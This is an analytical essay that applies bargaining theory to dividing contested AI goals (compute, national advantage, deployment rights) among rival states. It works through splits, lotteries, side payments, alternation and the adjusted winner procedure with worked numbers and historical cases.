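# Dividing contested AI goals to reduce conflict

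## Why rivals fight over what they could share

Bargaining theory, in political science and economics, studies how rivals settle disputes and why they sometimes fight when settling would have left them better off. One obstacle to settlement is an indivisible goal, meaning one for which no available split gives every claimant at least what it expects from fighting. Hendrycks (2025), director of the Center for AI Safety, gives an AI example in the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. He imagines a single training system so powerful that whoever has access to it will eventually dominate the world. Several parties want it, partly so that nobody else can use it to dominate them. They could split its compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems. But each share might be no better than the systems its holder already had, and the power that made the system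 worth wanting would be gone. Hendrycks concludes that it may be rational to fight for the whole.

That conclusion holds only if splitting the hardware is the only way to share the system. Rivals might instead divide its uses, its earnings or the time each spends running it. Governments and companies already contest control of compute, national advantage and the right to deploy powerful systems, and these goals raise the same problem. Can anyone divide them into parts that rivals would accept instead of resorting to fighting, sabotage or a race?

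### Why a deal should beat a fight

Wars recur despite the heavy losses they cause. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why leaders who take all of these losses into account still fight. He sets aside two familiar answers, that leaders are irrational and that they enjoy the gains while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. Both sides know beforehand that fighting will use up resources, so both would do better if they agreed on the likely result without going to war. Explaining war therefore requires showing what prevents that agreement, not just that leaders expect to gain from fighting.

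Fearon illustrates the point with two people who can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. They can also go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning all of it. War is therefore worth an average of $30 to each person ($50 minus the $20 cost), so both are better off with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, puts the idea in a form that applies to any prize. Set the value of the whole prize at 1. Side A wins a fight with probability *p*, side B wins with probability 1 − *p*, and fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the prize whoever wins. A therefore expects *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting, and B expects (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Now let *x* be A's share in a settlement. A prefers the settlement if *x* is more than *p*(1 − *d*). B gets 1 − *x*, and prefers the settlement if that is more than (1 − *p*)(1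 − *d*). Put the two conditions together and the deals that both sides like better than fighting are those where

*p*(1 − *d*) < *x* < *p*(1 − *d*) + *d*.

The bargaining range is the set of settlements that every side prefers to fighting. If each side has an even chance of winning (*p* = 0.5) and fighting destroys a fifth of the prize (*d* = 0.2), each expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from a fight, so both prefer any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6.

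The width of the range is *d*, the part of the prize that the fight would have destroyed, so a more destructive fight leaves more room for a deal. A change in relative strength shifts the range but doesn't close it. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.8, the range runs from 0.64 to 0.84, and A would rather fight than accept an equal split.

The same arithmetic applies to a lawsuit. In an example from Hendrycks, a customer who tripped in a shop has a 60 per cent chance of winning $40,000, and a trial would cost each party $10,000 in fees. The customer expects to gain $14,000 from a trial and the owner expects to lose $34,000, so both would do better with any settlement between those figures. The $20,000 difference equals their combined legal fees.

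Fearon names three assumptions behind this result: that there is some true probability of victory, which both sides know exists even if they estimate it differently; that leaders would not choose an all-or-nothing gamble over a sure share equal to the gamble's average outcome; and that the sides can divide the prize as finely as they need to. A claimant's value curve records how much it values each possible share of a goal, from none to all. The examples here also assume that this curve is a straight line, so half of the prize is worth half as much as the whole.

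### Three ways that bargaining fails

Rivals may miss a range of better deals for three reasons that Fearon accepts as logically sound: private information, commitment problems and indivisibility.

Private information is what a side knows about its own forces and will to fight that its rival does not. Suppose that each of the two people with the $100 feels sure of winning. Each then values war at $80, and no split of $100 gives both of them $80. Talking alone cannot correct the mistake, because a side may get a better deal by exaggerating its strength, and its rival knows this. AI could make the problem worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two states could go to war, each believing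 it had a good chance of winning.

Private information explains long wars less well. After a few years of fighting, each side usually knows what the other can do, yet Powell cites figures showing that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. He sees this as one reason to look harder at commitment problems, in which a deal that both sides prefer to fighting fails because at least one of them would later gain by breaking it. No higher authority enforces deals among states, and a shift in power can give one side a reason to break them. Verification, or checking that the other side is keeping an agreement, can expose a breach but does not by itself punish it.

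The problem with the training system is that it is indivisible. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of its compute would be worth only 0.1 to whoever held it, while each side expects 0.4 from a fight. Both sides would refuse half. If one side got the whole system, the other would get nothing and would refuse too. Both would accept shares worth between 0.4 and 0.6, but no available split provides them.

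Fearon doubts that many disputes are indivisible by nature. Most involve several issues at once, he argues, so a side that yields on one can usually receive something of value on another, which is called a side payment. He also considers alternation, and applies it to the dispute over the Spanish throne that set off the Franco-Prussian War. In principle, the two candidates could have taken turns as king. Presumably nobody proposed this, because it broke so many conventions that no government could have won support for it at home. The throne was indivisible for political reasons, and Fearon expects the same is true of most goals that states call indivisible.

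Powell goes further and argues that a lottery, an agreed random draw that gives the whole goal to one side without a fight, would always be better than fighting if the loser could be relied on to accept the result. He therefore classes indivisibility as a commitment problem, as does Hendrycks. Treating it separately is still useful here because indivisibility is the obstacle that a better division can remove.

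Dividing a contested goal directly addresses only one cause of conflict, indivisibility. Splitting the goal more finely can place a settlement inside the bargaining range where none existed before. It does not reveal how strong either side is or stop a side from coming back later for the rest. If two states fought over chips because both overestimated their chances of winning, a better way to split the chips would not have helped them. Division might still change how hard rivals compete, for example through a guaranteed share that a side receives no matter who wins or how much it spends on competing.

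### Three goals that rivals contest

Control of compute means deciding who may buy the most advanced AI chips, build data centres with them or rent time on them. The main rivals are the United States and China. The US government has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, though it licenses some sales. According to AP's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026), it issued new rules in November 2026 against remote access, in which a customer in China uses American chips in another country. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that such access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. The rules also require companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil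 to obtain American licences for advanced chips. The contest therefore also involves third countries and the firms that sell chips or rent them out.

China's foreign ministry called the new US restrictions on AI chip exports economic coercion and promised unspecified measures in response, according to the German wire report *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* (dpa-AFX, 2026). The report also describes a US indictment alleging that smugglers got around the controls by using hairdryers to move serial-number labels onto dummy servers, hiding that the real ones had gone to China.

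National advantage is the lead over other states, in wealth, technology or military strength, that a country gains from AI. It is at least partly a positional good, meaning that its value depends on having more of it than others do. Even if two countries both grow richer, only one can be ahead on a given measure. The most extreme form is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for a country to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so.

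Here too the main contestants are the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and note that in 2024 a congressional commission on relations with China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They also judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, which would be far more capable than AGI. If they are right, part of this contest stems from what Americans believe about Chinese aims, and a plan for sharing out the lead would not change that belief.

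Deployment rights are the authority to decide who may use an AI system, where, and for what. Developers, governments and rival states all claim some of this authority. Singh reports that Chinese developers fear an American ban on their open-weight models, systems whose trained parameters anyone can download. Military use is also disputed. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and President Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in every military decision that relies on AI, though neither government included this in a written statement after the talks. People within a country also disagree. VOA quotes a Democratic member of Congress who wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and a president who opposes any rule that would "stifle" it.

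### War, sabotage and racing

For bargaining, conflict counts as destructive when it uses up part of what the rivals want or puts it at risk. Conflict over AI could mean war, sabotage, or a race in which developers cut back on safety.

A war might start before anyone holds a decisive lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not trample them if it gained such a lead. Adversaries who felt sure that it would trample them might attack first, while they could still prevent the lead. The paper treats that case as the hardest to defuse and holds that credible restraint could work much better where adversaries are unsure what the United States will gain or do.

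War can also destroy compute. Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) describes structural damage, power failures, and flooding from the fire-suppression systems. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had aimed at the Bahrain site because Amazon hosted US military work there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. In mid-September, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) still listed Amazon data centres in both countries as offline. The episode shows that a few drones can put computing capacity out of use for half a year, whichever side wins. It is not evidence about motives for fighting over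 AI, because Iran was not fighting for control of it.

Sabotage means damaging a rival's chips, data centres, networks or models, often in secret, while stopping short of open war. Hendrycks mentions cyberattacks on critical infrastructure as a way to weaken an adversary before a larger conflict. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that an attacker had secretly compromised its systems, and so misjudge its chances.

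Rivals can race without attacking each other. Hendrycks uses a two-player bidding model to explain why AI companies cut corners on safety as they develop and release systems. Rendall and colleagues fear that states will do the same, with the added risk that humans lose control of the systems they build. Powell's arithmetic also applies to races. If racing carries a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves nothing for anybody, then *d* is 0.2, and two evenly matched rivals have the same range of better deals as before, from 0.4 to 0.6. The range is wider if the disaster would leave them worse off than losing the race.

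A wide range does not slow the race by itself, though. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a race to AGI with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, a first strike begins to pay only when the prize reaches

*V\** = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*,

where *π* is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* is the damage if it fails, and *I* is a fixed cost of acting. With *π* = 0.5 and *I* = 10, raising *D* from 100 to 200 lifts the threshold from 120 to 220, so the prospect of a worse war holds both sides back. In the paper's model of the AGI race, *D* drops out of the threshold for deployment altogether. A side that waits does not make the catastrophe any less likely, since its rival may cause it anyway, and so the size of the catastrophe gives neither side a reason to wait alone.

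## When half of a goal is worth less than half

In Powell's basic arithmetic, half of a goal is worth half as much as the whole, but many goals lose more than half their value when divided. When India and Pakistan divided the property of British India in 1947, officials tore some library books in two. Pakistan got A to K of one dictionary and India got the rest. Young tells this story in *Dividing the Indivisible* (1994) and points out that people can divide almost anything if they are willing to ruin it. When they call something indivisible, they usually mean that it would lose much of its value in pieces.

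Very few goals are physically indivisible, but many lose value when divided. How much they lose depends on the method of division. Two heirs would ruin a Picasso by cutting it in half, but they would lose very little by hanging it in their homes in alternate months. A wall through Jerusalem would destroy much of what people value in the city, but a council that included all its religious and ethnic groups might not. Other goals lose value when divided because they need to be pursued at a large scale. During the Law of the Sea negotiations of the 1970s, developing countries wanted part of the mineral wealth on the ocean floor, but only large operations could mine it at a profit. A value curve therefore describes a goal under a particular method of division, and a better method can change the curve.

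### When a split can work

Suppose a share *x* of a goal is worth *x*ᵏ to whoever holds it, so the whole goal is worth 1. If *k* is 1, value rises in proportion to the share. If *k* is below 1, the earlier parts of the goal add more value than the later parts, so half the goal is worth more than half as much as the whole. If *k* is above 1, the later parts add more, so half the goal is worth less than half as much as the whole. Real value curves need not follow this formula, but it makes the effect of their shape easy to calculate.

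If the two sides are evenly matched, each expects (1 − *d*)/2 from a fight that destroys a fraction *d* of the goal's value. A side will settle for a share *x* only if the share is worth at least that much:

*x*ᵏ ≥ (1 − *d*)/2.

Both sides have the same odds and the same curve, so both demand the same minimum share. Two such shares fit into one goal only if neither is larger than half. In other words, half of the goal must be worth at least as much as a fight:

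(1/2)ᵏ ≥ (1 − *d*)/2.

Doubling both sides of this gives 2¹⁻ᵏ ≥ 1 − *d*, which rearranges to

*d* ≥ 1 − 2¹⁻ᵏ.

Two halves are worth (1/2)ᵏ each, or 2¹⁻ᵏ together, so the rivals lose 1 − 2¹⁻ᵏ of the goal's value by dividing it evenly. This condition therefore means that they can find an acceptable split only if they lose no more by dividing the goal than by fighting over it.

If a fight would destroy a fifth of the goal's value, each side expects 0.4 from it. With *k* = 0.5, a share of 0.16 is also worth 0.4, because the square root of 0.16 is 0.4. Both sides would therefore accept any split that gives A between 0.16 and 0.84. Half of the goal is worth 0.71 to each side, so both would prefer an even split even to a fight that destroyed nothing. Fearon likewise argues that leaders who dislike risk have a range of acceptable deals even if war destroys nothing.

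With *k* = 1, the range narrows to the earlier 0.4 to 0.6. With *k* = 2, a share must be 0.632 to be worth 0.4, and two such shares add up to about 1.26 goals. An even split would be worth only 0.25 to each side, so both would rather fight. At this *k*, both sides will accept a split only if fighting destroys at least half of the prize.

If a fight would destroy a fifth of the goal's value, an even split is acceptable only up to a *k* of about 1.32, where half of the goal is worth exactly 0.4. The all-powerful training system that Hendrycks imagines could have a much higher *k*. If half of its compute were worth only 0.1, *k* would be about 3.3, and an even split would be acceptable only if fighting destroyed at least 80 per cent of the system's value.

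Unequal odds do not make a split much easier to agree on. With *k* = 2 and *d* = 0.2, a side with an 80 per cent chance of winning expects 0.64 from a fight and so demands 0.8 of the goal. Its rival expects 0.16 and demands 0.4. These demands total 1.2, so no split satisfies both sides. Extra claimants make a split harder to find. If *n* rivals are evenly matched and the winner of a fight takes everything, a split is possible only if *d* ≥ 1 − *n*¹⁻ᵏ. With *k* = 2, three rivals can agree on a split only if the fight would destroy at least two-thirds of the goal's value, and five only if it would destroy at least 80 per cent.

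Fearon assumes that leaders avoid all-or-nothing gambles, which excludes curves with *k* above 1. He defends this as a judgement about temperament, arguing that a leader who liked such gambles would resemble a compulsive gambler and that few leaders have been like that, with Hitler as a possible exception. That defence works for a goal such as money or farmland, which stays useful in smaller amounts. It is weaker for a goal that loses its use when divided, because preferring a gamble is then not reckless, as with an heir who would rather toss a coin for the Picasso than own half a canvas.

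### Goals with a threshold

Some goals are worth nothing to a party that gets less than a certain share of them. When the International Whaling Commission banned almost all whaling in 1982, it let Alaskan Inuit continue their traditional hunt. It could have divided the same number of whales among all the whaling countries, but Young judges that a handful would have been no better than none to Japan or Russia.

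A goal is hardest for two rivals to divide when it has value only for a side with more than half of it. Votes in a company are like this if a simple majority decides everything. Two sides cannot both have a majority, so every split leaves at least one with nothing of value. That side would rather fight, even if fighting destroyed 99 per cent of the prize, because a small chance of a small remainder is better than nothing. A more destructive fight would make a split acceptable only if it left the winner with nothing too.

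A goal is easier to divide when each rival needs only a small share to get its full value. If 30 per cent were enough, two rivals could take half each and lose nothing. They have a problem only when the shares they need add up to more than the whole. For rivals with equal needs, that means more than half each if there are two, or more than a third each if there are three. Beliefs matter too, because a government that wrongly thinks it needs 60 per cent of something will bargain as though it did.

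### Drawing lots

Rivals who cannot split a goal can still draw lots for it. Powell argues that war is itself a lottery, and a destructive one, so the rivals could agree on a random draw with the same odds and destroy nothing. If A would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would destroy a fraction *d* of the goal's value, then A would expect *p* from the draw instead of *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting. B would expect 1 − *p* instead of (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). With even odds and *d* = 0.2, a coin toss is worth 0.5 to each side, compared with 0.4 from fighting.

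The shape of the value curve does not affect this result, because a toss gives each side either the whole goal or none of it, and those outcomes are worth 1 and 0 on every curve. Powell's argument therefore also applies to a goal with *k* = 2 or to one that only a majority holder can use.

Rivals can also adjust the odds in a random draw as finely as they like, even when they cannot divide the goal that finely. The ranges from Powell's basic arithmetic then apply to A's chance of winning the draw, so a much stronger side would refuse a fair coin toss but accept one weighted enough in its favor.

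An even split is worth (1/2)ᵏ to each side and the coin toss is worth 0.5, so the split is better only when *k* is below 1. The split is worth 0.71 at *k* = 0.5, the same as the toss at *k* = 1, and 0.25 at *k* = 2.

Powell extends the argument to any costly way of settling a dispute, however complicated, as long as both sides agree on their chances. If they disagree, the argument can fail, because two overconfident rivals may find no random draw or split that suits them both. Powell compares a draw to binding arbitration, which companies in a contract dispute should prefer to a trial if it offers them similar chances for less money. Arbitration is no longer attractive if the loser can ignore the ruling and go to court anyway.

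Fearon mentions Mafia families that apparently avoided wars by drawing lots for construction contracts. Young, however, finds that lotteries are very rare when the stakes are high. He cites a survey about where to put a hazardous waste site in Austria, in which 62 per cent of respondents thought it wrong to choose by lot, even among communities that were about equally suitable.

Risk aversion, one of Young's explanations, accounts for why people prefer a sure share to a draw, but not why they would rather fight, since a fight is also a gamble. His other explanation, envy and regret after the result, is more of a problem for Powell's proposal. During the partition of India, an aide to the viceroy tossed a coin for two sets of state carriages, six trimmed in gold and six in silver. India won the gold set, and Pakistan's representative was furious, even though the stakes were low and Pakistan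 still received six carriages. The aide had considered a second toss for a leftover ceremonial horn, but seeing this anger, he took the horn himself.

### Coin tosses in the laboratory

Economists have tested whether people will toss a coin for a prize they cannot share. In *When Parity Promotes Peace*, Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2014) recruited 180 students at an American university and had them compete in pairs for 100 francs of laboratory money. In a fight, each player bid up to 100 francs and lost the bid, win or lose, but a higher bid gave a better chance of winning. One player in each pair was stronger, with francs that counted one and a half times as much as the rival's in some sessions and four times as much in others. In half of the sessions, the players could avoid the fight if both agreed to be bound by the toss of a fair coin. They played 30 rounds, changing roles and partners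 halfway through.

The toss was worth 50 francs on average. In the more equal pairs, a fight was theoretically worth 36 francs to the stronger player, who should therefore have agreed to toss. In the unequal pairs, a fight was theoretically worth 64 francs to the stronger player, who should have refused. The weaker player should always have agreed.

The students' choices shifted in the directions theory predicted but did not match the predictions closely. The more equal pairs fought in 40 per cent of rounds, although theory predicted no fights, and the unequal pairs fought in 63 per cent, although theory predicted a fight every time. Stronger players refused the coin 33 per cent of the time in the more equal pairs and 60 per cent in the unequal ones. Weaker players refused it 13 per cent of the time in the more equal pairs and 6 per cent in the unequal ones. Kimbrough and colleagues suggest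 that the stronger players often chose badly because they had little to gain from choosing well. The right decision was worth only 14 francs to them on average.

Having the coin available still saved a lot of money. The prize minus both bids rose from 45 to 76 francs a round in the more equal pairs, and from 55 to 76 in the unequal pairs. The researchers tested only a fair coin, and a weighted one might have saved more. In theory, both players in the unequal pairs would have done better with any coin that gave the stronger player between a 64 and a 96 per cent chance of winning.

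Nobody in that experiment could back out after losing, but *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* (Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues, 2013) let either player reject the result of the toss after seeing it and force a fight. The 198 students played in pairs of equal strength, again for a prize of 100 francs, this time worth one dollar. In theory, each player in a fight would bid 25 francs for an even chance of winning 100, so fighting was worth 25 francs on average. Accepting a lost toss was worth nothing, so a player who cared only about money would never have accepted one.

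Most losers accepted anyway. In one version of the experiment, the computer always tossed the coin. In a second, both players had to ask for the toss, and in a third, they also had to pay 5 francs each.

| Version | Rounds with a toss | Losers who accepted | Losers who forced a fight | Rounds without a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic toss | 100% | 58% | 42% | 54% |
| Optional, free | 71% | 61% | 39% | 41% |
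| Optional, 5 francs each | 26% | 78% | 22% | 20% |

Losers were more likely to accept the result of a toss when both players had paid to see it. Kimbrough and colleagues think that paying showed a player's willingness to cooperate and kept out people who did not intend to accept a loss. But few pairs were willing to pay, so this version also had the most fights. A fee seems to be a good way to find rivals who will honour a toss, but it is unlikely to persuade the rest. Five of the pairs who never paid for a toss fought in every round that the researchers analysed, but bid so little that together they earned more than they could have by tossing every time.

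These acceptance rates are probably higher than they would be in a single high-stakes dispute. Each player kept the same partner for all 30 rounds, so someone who accepted a loss could expect to win a later toss, and over time the coin worked much like taking turns. The researchers list concern for reputation among the possible reasons for accepting. Their main results cover rounds 5 to 29, which leaves out the final round, the only one with no toss after it, although they report that other cutoffs did not change the overall findings. A state that lost a draw for a decisive strategic advantage would give up far more than a dollar and could not count on another round.

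### The loser's choice

Before the coin is tossed, both sides prefer the toss to a fight. Afterwards the loser has nothing, and if the odds of winning a fight have not changed, it still expects 0.4 from fighting. It will fight unless it would lose more than 0.4 by breaking the agreement.

An even split does not create this temptation. On a straight value curve, the split and the toss are both worth 0.5 on average, but after a split each side holds 0.5 and would expect only 0.4 from a fight. Rivals may have good reason to choose a split even when a toss is worth more. With *k* = 1.2, half of the goal is worth about 0.44, which is less than the toss is worth but more than a fight, so neither side gains by attacking later. Once *k* passes 1.32, both sides would rather fight than keep an even split, so the split loses this advantage.

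For goals with steeper curves, or with a threshold above one half, the rivals can still find a draw that both prefer to fighting. The problem of indivisibility then becomes whether the loser will accept the result. The winner cannot solve this by handing back part of the same goal. With *k* = 2, the loser would need 63 per cent of it to prefer peace, which would leave the winner with a share worth 0.14, much less than it could expect from a fight. The loser's reason to accept must therefore come from outside the goal, either as a penalty for fighting or as a concession on another matter.

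## Trading one part of a goal for another

When one side takes a whole goal, a side payment can give the other a reason to accept the loss. Suppose again that two evenly matched sides each expect 0.4 from a fight over a goal worth 1. If A takes the goal, B will settle for anything else it values at more than 0.4. A can give up anything it values at less than 0.6 and do better than fighting. A side payment worth 0.5 to both would leave each side with 0.5, however steep the value curves, because the goal stays whole.

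With other odds, the payment must be worth more than (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B and cost A less than 1 − *p*(1 − *d*). These limits differ by *d*. If both sides value money equally, the range of payments both would accept is as wide as the range of splits both would accept if dividing the goal lost none of its value.

Issue linkage, or bargaining over several disputes together, can give the two sides more room for a deal. A dollar is worth about as much to the payer as to the receiver, but a concession on another dispute may hurt one side little and help the other a lot. If lifting a trade restriction made A worse off by 0.1 and B better off by 0.5, A would end up with 0.9 and B with 0.5. If lifting it hurt A as much as it helped B, linkage would be no better than cash.

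When B accepts a side payment, it gives up only its chance of winning the goal in a fight. That chance is worth 0.4 here, while the goal itself is worth 1. Hendrycks is therefore too strict in writing that side payments work only when they are worth more than the goal itself.

### Payments in past conflicts

Hendrycks cites the American purchase of the Philippines as a successful side payment, crediting the offer of $20 million to Spain with resolving the Spanish-American War. But the United States paid the money under the 1898 peace treaty, after Spain had lost a war that began over Cuba. The payment may have made the terms easier for Spain to accept, but it did not avert a war. Spain was also the only claimant paid. Filipino nationalists, who had declared independence in June 1898, went to war with the United States early in 1899.

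Hendrycks's example of a failed side payment is the Munich Agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Germany annex parts of Czechoslovakia. But Hitler was demanding that land, so Britain and France were conceding the contested goal rather than compensating him for giving it up. Powell cites the same crisis as a case in which the disputed land affected each side's future bargaining power. A side payment can also shift future bargaining power. A state that gave its rival advanced chips in return for a concession elsewhere might face a stronger rival in the next dispute.

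Israel's return of the Sinai to Egypt fits the idea of a side payment better. Under the Camp David Accords, as Young describes them, Egypt got the land back and Israel got various concessions, including diplomatic recognition. This deal also came after wars over the territory, but the two countries have not fought a war since. Recognition mattered a great deal to Israel and took no land or money from Egypt, although it may have seriously hurt Egypt's leaders in other ways.

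### Separating a goal into rights

Rivals can sometimes make a trade within a single goal, without bringing in another dispute, because the goal may contain several things that they value differently. When a good can't be physically divided, Young recommends creating rights to use it and dividing those. For example, the United States divided use of the atmosphere by giving power stations permits to emit sulphur dioxide, roughly in proportion to their past emissions, and letting them trade the permits within set areas.

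Rivals could separate the rights to use an AI system, veto certain uses, inspect what others do with it, and earn money from it. Some of these are easier to share than others. Revenue can be split in half, and both sides can hold full inspection rights because one side's inspections don't limit the other's. The right to use the system is harder to share because computing time used by one side is unavailable to the other. Both sides can hold vetoes, but if these cover too many uses, the system may end up doing nothing.

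Separation works best when the sides want the system for different reasons. One side might mainly fear an attack and care most about inspection and veto rights, while the other might mainly want income. If each side wants the system to keep the other from having it, no set of partial rights will satisfy them both.

Rivals can also take turns. This gives each side the whole goal for part of the time, so it suits goals with steep value curves, as long as they keep their value when the holder changes. The drawback is that one side has to wait. Suppose each turn is worth a fraction *δ* of the turn before, and that holding the goal in every turn would be worth 1. The side that goes first then gets 1/(1 + *δ*) and the other gets *δ*/(1 + *δ*). If *δ* is 0.9, these come to 0.53 and 0.47. If *δ* is 0.5, they come to 0.67 and 0.33, and the side that has to wait would rather fight for 0.4. When the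 sides are evenly matched, the one that goes second will agree only if

*δ* ≥ (1 − *d*)/(1 + *d*),

which is 0.67 when *d* is 0.2. Shorter turns help, because the goal loses less value during each one. New chips and models quickly make older ones less valuable, so a side might wait a week for its turn on an AI system but not three years. Even short turns fail if the first holder can use the system to cancel the arrangement, as it could with a decisive strategic advantage.

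Actual settlements often combine these methods. In Vienna after the Second World War, Britain, France, the United States and the Soviet Union each ran one sector of the city. The four ran the centre jointly through a council, which they took turns chairing. Young contrasts Vienna with Berlin, where a wall was built.

### The adjusted winner procedure

Once rivals have separated a goal into parts, they still have to decide who gets what. Steven Brams and Alan Taylor devised a method for two parties, which they named adjusted winner. Each party spreads 100 points over the parts to show how much it values them and gives the figures in confidence to a neutral mediator. Suppose that A and B are dividing a shared AI project and give these invented values:

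| Part | A's points | B's points | Goes first to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 40 | 30 | A |
| Deployment rights | 20 | 35 | B |
| Veto | 15 | 25 | B |
| Revenue | 25 | 10 | A |

The mediator starts by giving each part to the side that values it more. A gets compute and revenue, worth 65 points to A, and B gets deployment rights and the veto, worth 60 points to B. The mediator then moves something from A to B to make the totals equal, starting with whatever costs A least for each point that B gains. Moving compute costs A 1.33 points for each point B gains (40/30), and moving revenue costs 2.5 (25/10), so compute goes first. If *t* is the fraction of the compute that moves, the totals are equal when

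65 − 40*t* = 60 + 30*t*,

so *t* is 1/14. Each side ends up with about 62 points.

Splitting every part in half would have given each side 50 points, so each gains about 12 from the trade. When its assumptions hold, the method guarantees that both sides get the same number of points, that neither would prefer the other's package, and that no other division would make one side better off without hurting the other (Bredereck, Sun and colleagues, *Adjusted Winner*, 2026).

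One side may still prefer fighting to an equal division. If a fight would destroy a fifth of the project's value, evenly matched rivals each expect 40 points from it and would accept the 62 that an equal division gives them. But if A has an 80 per cent chance of winning, it expects 64 points from a fight and would refuse 62. It would accept the mediator's starting allocation, which gives it 65. B would accept that too, since it gets 60 points and expects only 16 from a fight.

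### Lies, missing pieces and parts that nobody can cut

The method depends on both sides reporting their values honestly, and a side that knows its rival's values can gain by lying. B could pretend to want the same things as A, while claiming slightly more points than A for the two parts it means to keep. It might claim 39 points for compute, 21 for deployment rights, 16 for the veto and 24 for revenue. B would then appear to have only 37 points after the first step, so the mediator would move 35 per cent of the compute to B. By their true values, B would get about 71 points and A 51.

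A can lie in the same way by claiming 31, 34, 24 and 11. If both lie, the mediator gives A the deployment rights and the veto, and B most of the compute and all the revenue, nearly the reverse of what they want. Each gets about 38 points, slightly less than the 40 it would expect from an even fight. Keeping the figures confidential prevents this only if neither side can guess what the other wants.

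Some methods do not ask the parties to say how much they value each item. Young explains that countries in the Law of the Sea negotiations adopted a version of the rule that one child cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece. A company that wanted to mine the seabed had to prepare two sites, and an international enterprise acting for developing countries could pick either one, so the company had a good reason to make both worth having. The method works for things that come in similar pairs, but it would be harder to use for an AI project with one data centre and one veto.

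Adjusted winner also assumes that a package is worth the sum of its parts. In the example, A gets most of the compute but no deployment rights. Suppose all the compute were worth 40 points to A if it could deploy what it trained, but only 10 if it couldn't. A's package would then be worth about 34 points, and A would rather fight. The rivals could treat compute and deployment rights as a single part, but they would then have fewer parts to trade.

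The parties could also trade again afterwards. When the University of Louvain in Belgium split into Flemish and French-speaking universities, the two sides divided the library by taking alternate volumes from each shelf, which broke up sets of journals. They then swapped half of one set for half of another until they had complete sets again. Young thinks the slow process was arguably worth the trouble, because both sides started with roughly equal shares and both gained from the swaps.

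Another assumption is that the mediator can divide one of the parts and that a slice's value is proportional to its size. If the compute had a steep value curve, with *k* = 2, A would lose 5.5 points instead of 2.9 by giving up a fourteenth of it, and B would gain less than a fifth of a point. Dividing the revenue would be better. If A kept all the compute and gave B a seventh of the revenue, each would have 61.4 points, almost as many as in the original result.

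Bredereck and colleagues suggest selling one part and sharing the money when no part is easy to divide. In their example, a couple, Alex and Belle, are dividing a watch, four artworks and a designer bag. Adjusted winner would give Belle the art, the bag and about 6 per cent of the watch. If they instead sell the watch for the equivalent of 50 points, Alex can keep the art and 8 points of the money, and Belle can keep the bag and the other 42. Each then has 52 points, less than one point below what they would in theory get by dividing the watch.

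If A and B could sell their compute for money worth 35 points, A could take the revenue and all the money from the sale, B could take the deployment rights and the veto, and each would have 60 points. But the buyer would then own the compute, and states that want compute partly for their own security may not want to create another rival. Bredereck and colleagues' model lets the parties mark such things as unsellable. The model's guarantees are weaker than the original method's, because sometimes every possible plan leaves one side preferring the other's package.

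### Looking for trades in a real conflict

*Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* (Cavatorta, Groom and Sher, 2025) tests whether linking issues can produce deals that both Israelis and Palestinians want. In spring 2022, the researchers surveyed 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis about possible peace deals. Each deal kept or changed the status quo on each of eight issues, such as settlements, statehood, prisoners and water, giving 256 combinations. Each person ranked eight deals and the status quo. The researchers used these rankings to estimate how much each population valued each change.

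Individually, most of the changes pleased one population and displeased the other. The clearest exception was free access to holy sites, which Palestinians wanted and Israelis did not mind. But 55 of the 256 possible combinations were better than the status quo for both populations. All 55 included Palestinian recognition of Israel as the nation-state of the Jewish people, the change Israelis valued most. The deal with the greatest joint gain included recognition, freedom of movement, access to holy sites and a release of prisoners. It left unchanged settlements, jurisdiction, the capitals and water rights.

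The results also give some support to trading rights to use something when its ownership is too hard to settle. Both populations preferred a deal that combined recognition, free movement and access to holy sites over one that combined recognition, an independent Palestinian state and water rights in proportion to population. Both would have gained from either deal, but changes to where people could go were easier to combine than changes to who governed.

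These deals beat the status quo of 2022, but they may not beat what each side expected from a fight. Cavatorta and colleagues also assumed, as adjusted winner does, that the values of the parts add up, and they surveyed the public rather than the leaders who would have to sign. They collected their data before the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the war that followed, and violence seems to leave less room for agreement. Among Israelis who had suffered violence in the conflict or knew a victim, fewer than 30 deals were acceptable to both sides, compared with 99 among other Israelis. The gap in views between these two groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and region, though the groups may differ in other ways.

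### When payment makes things worse

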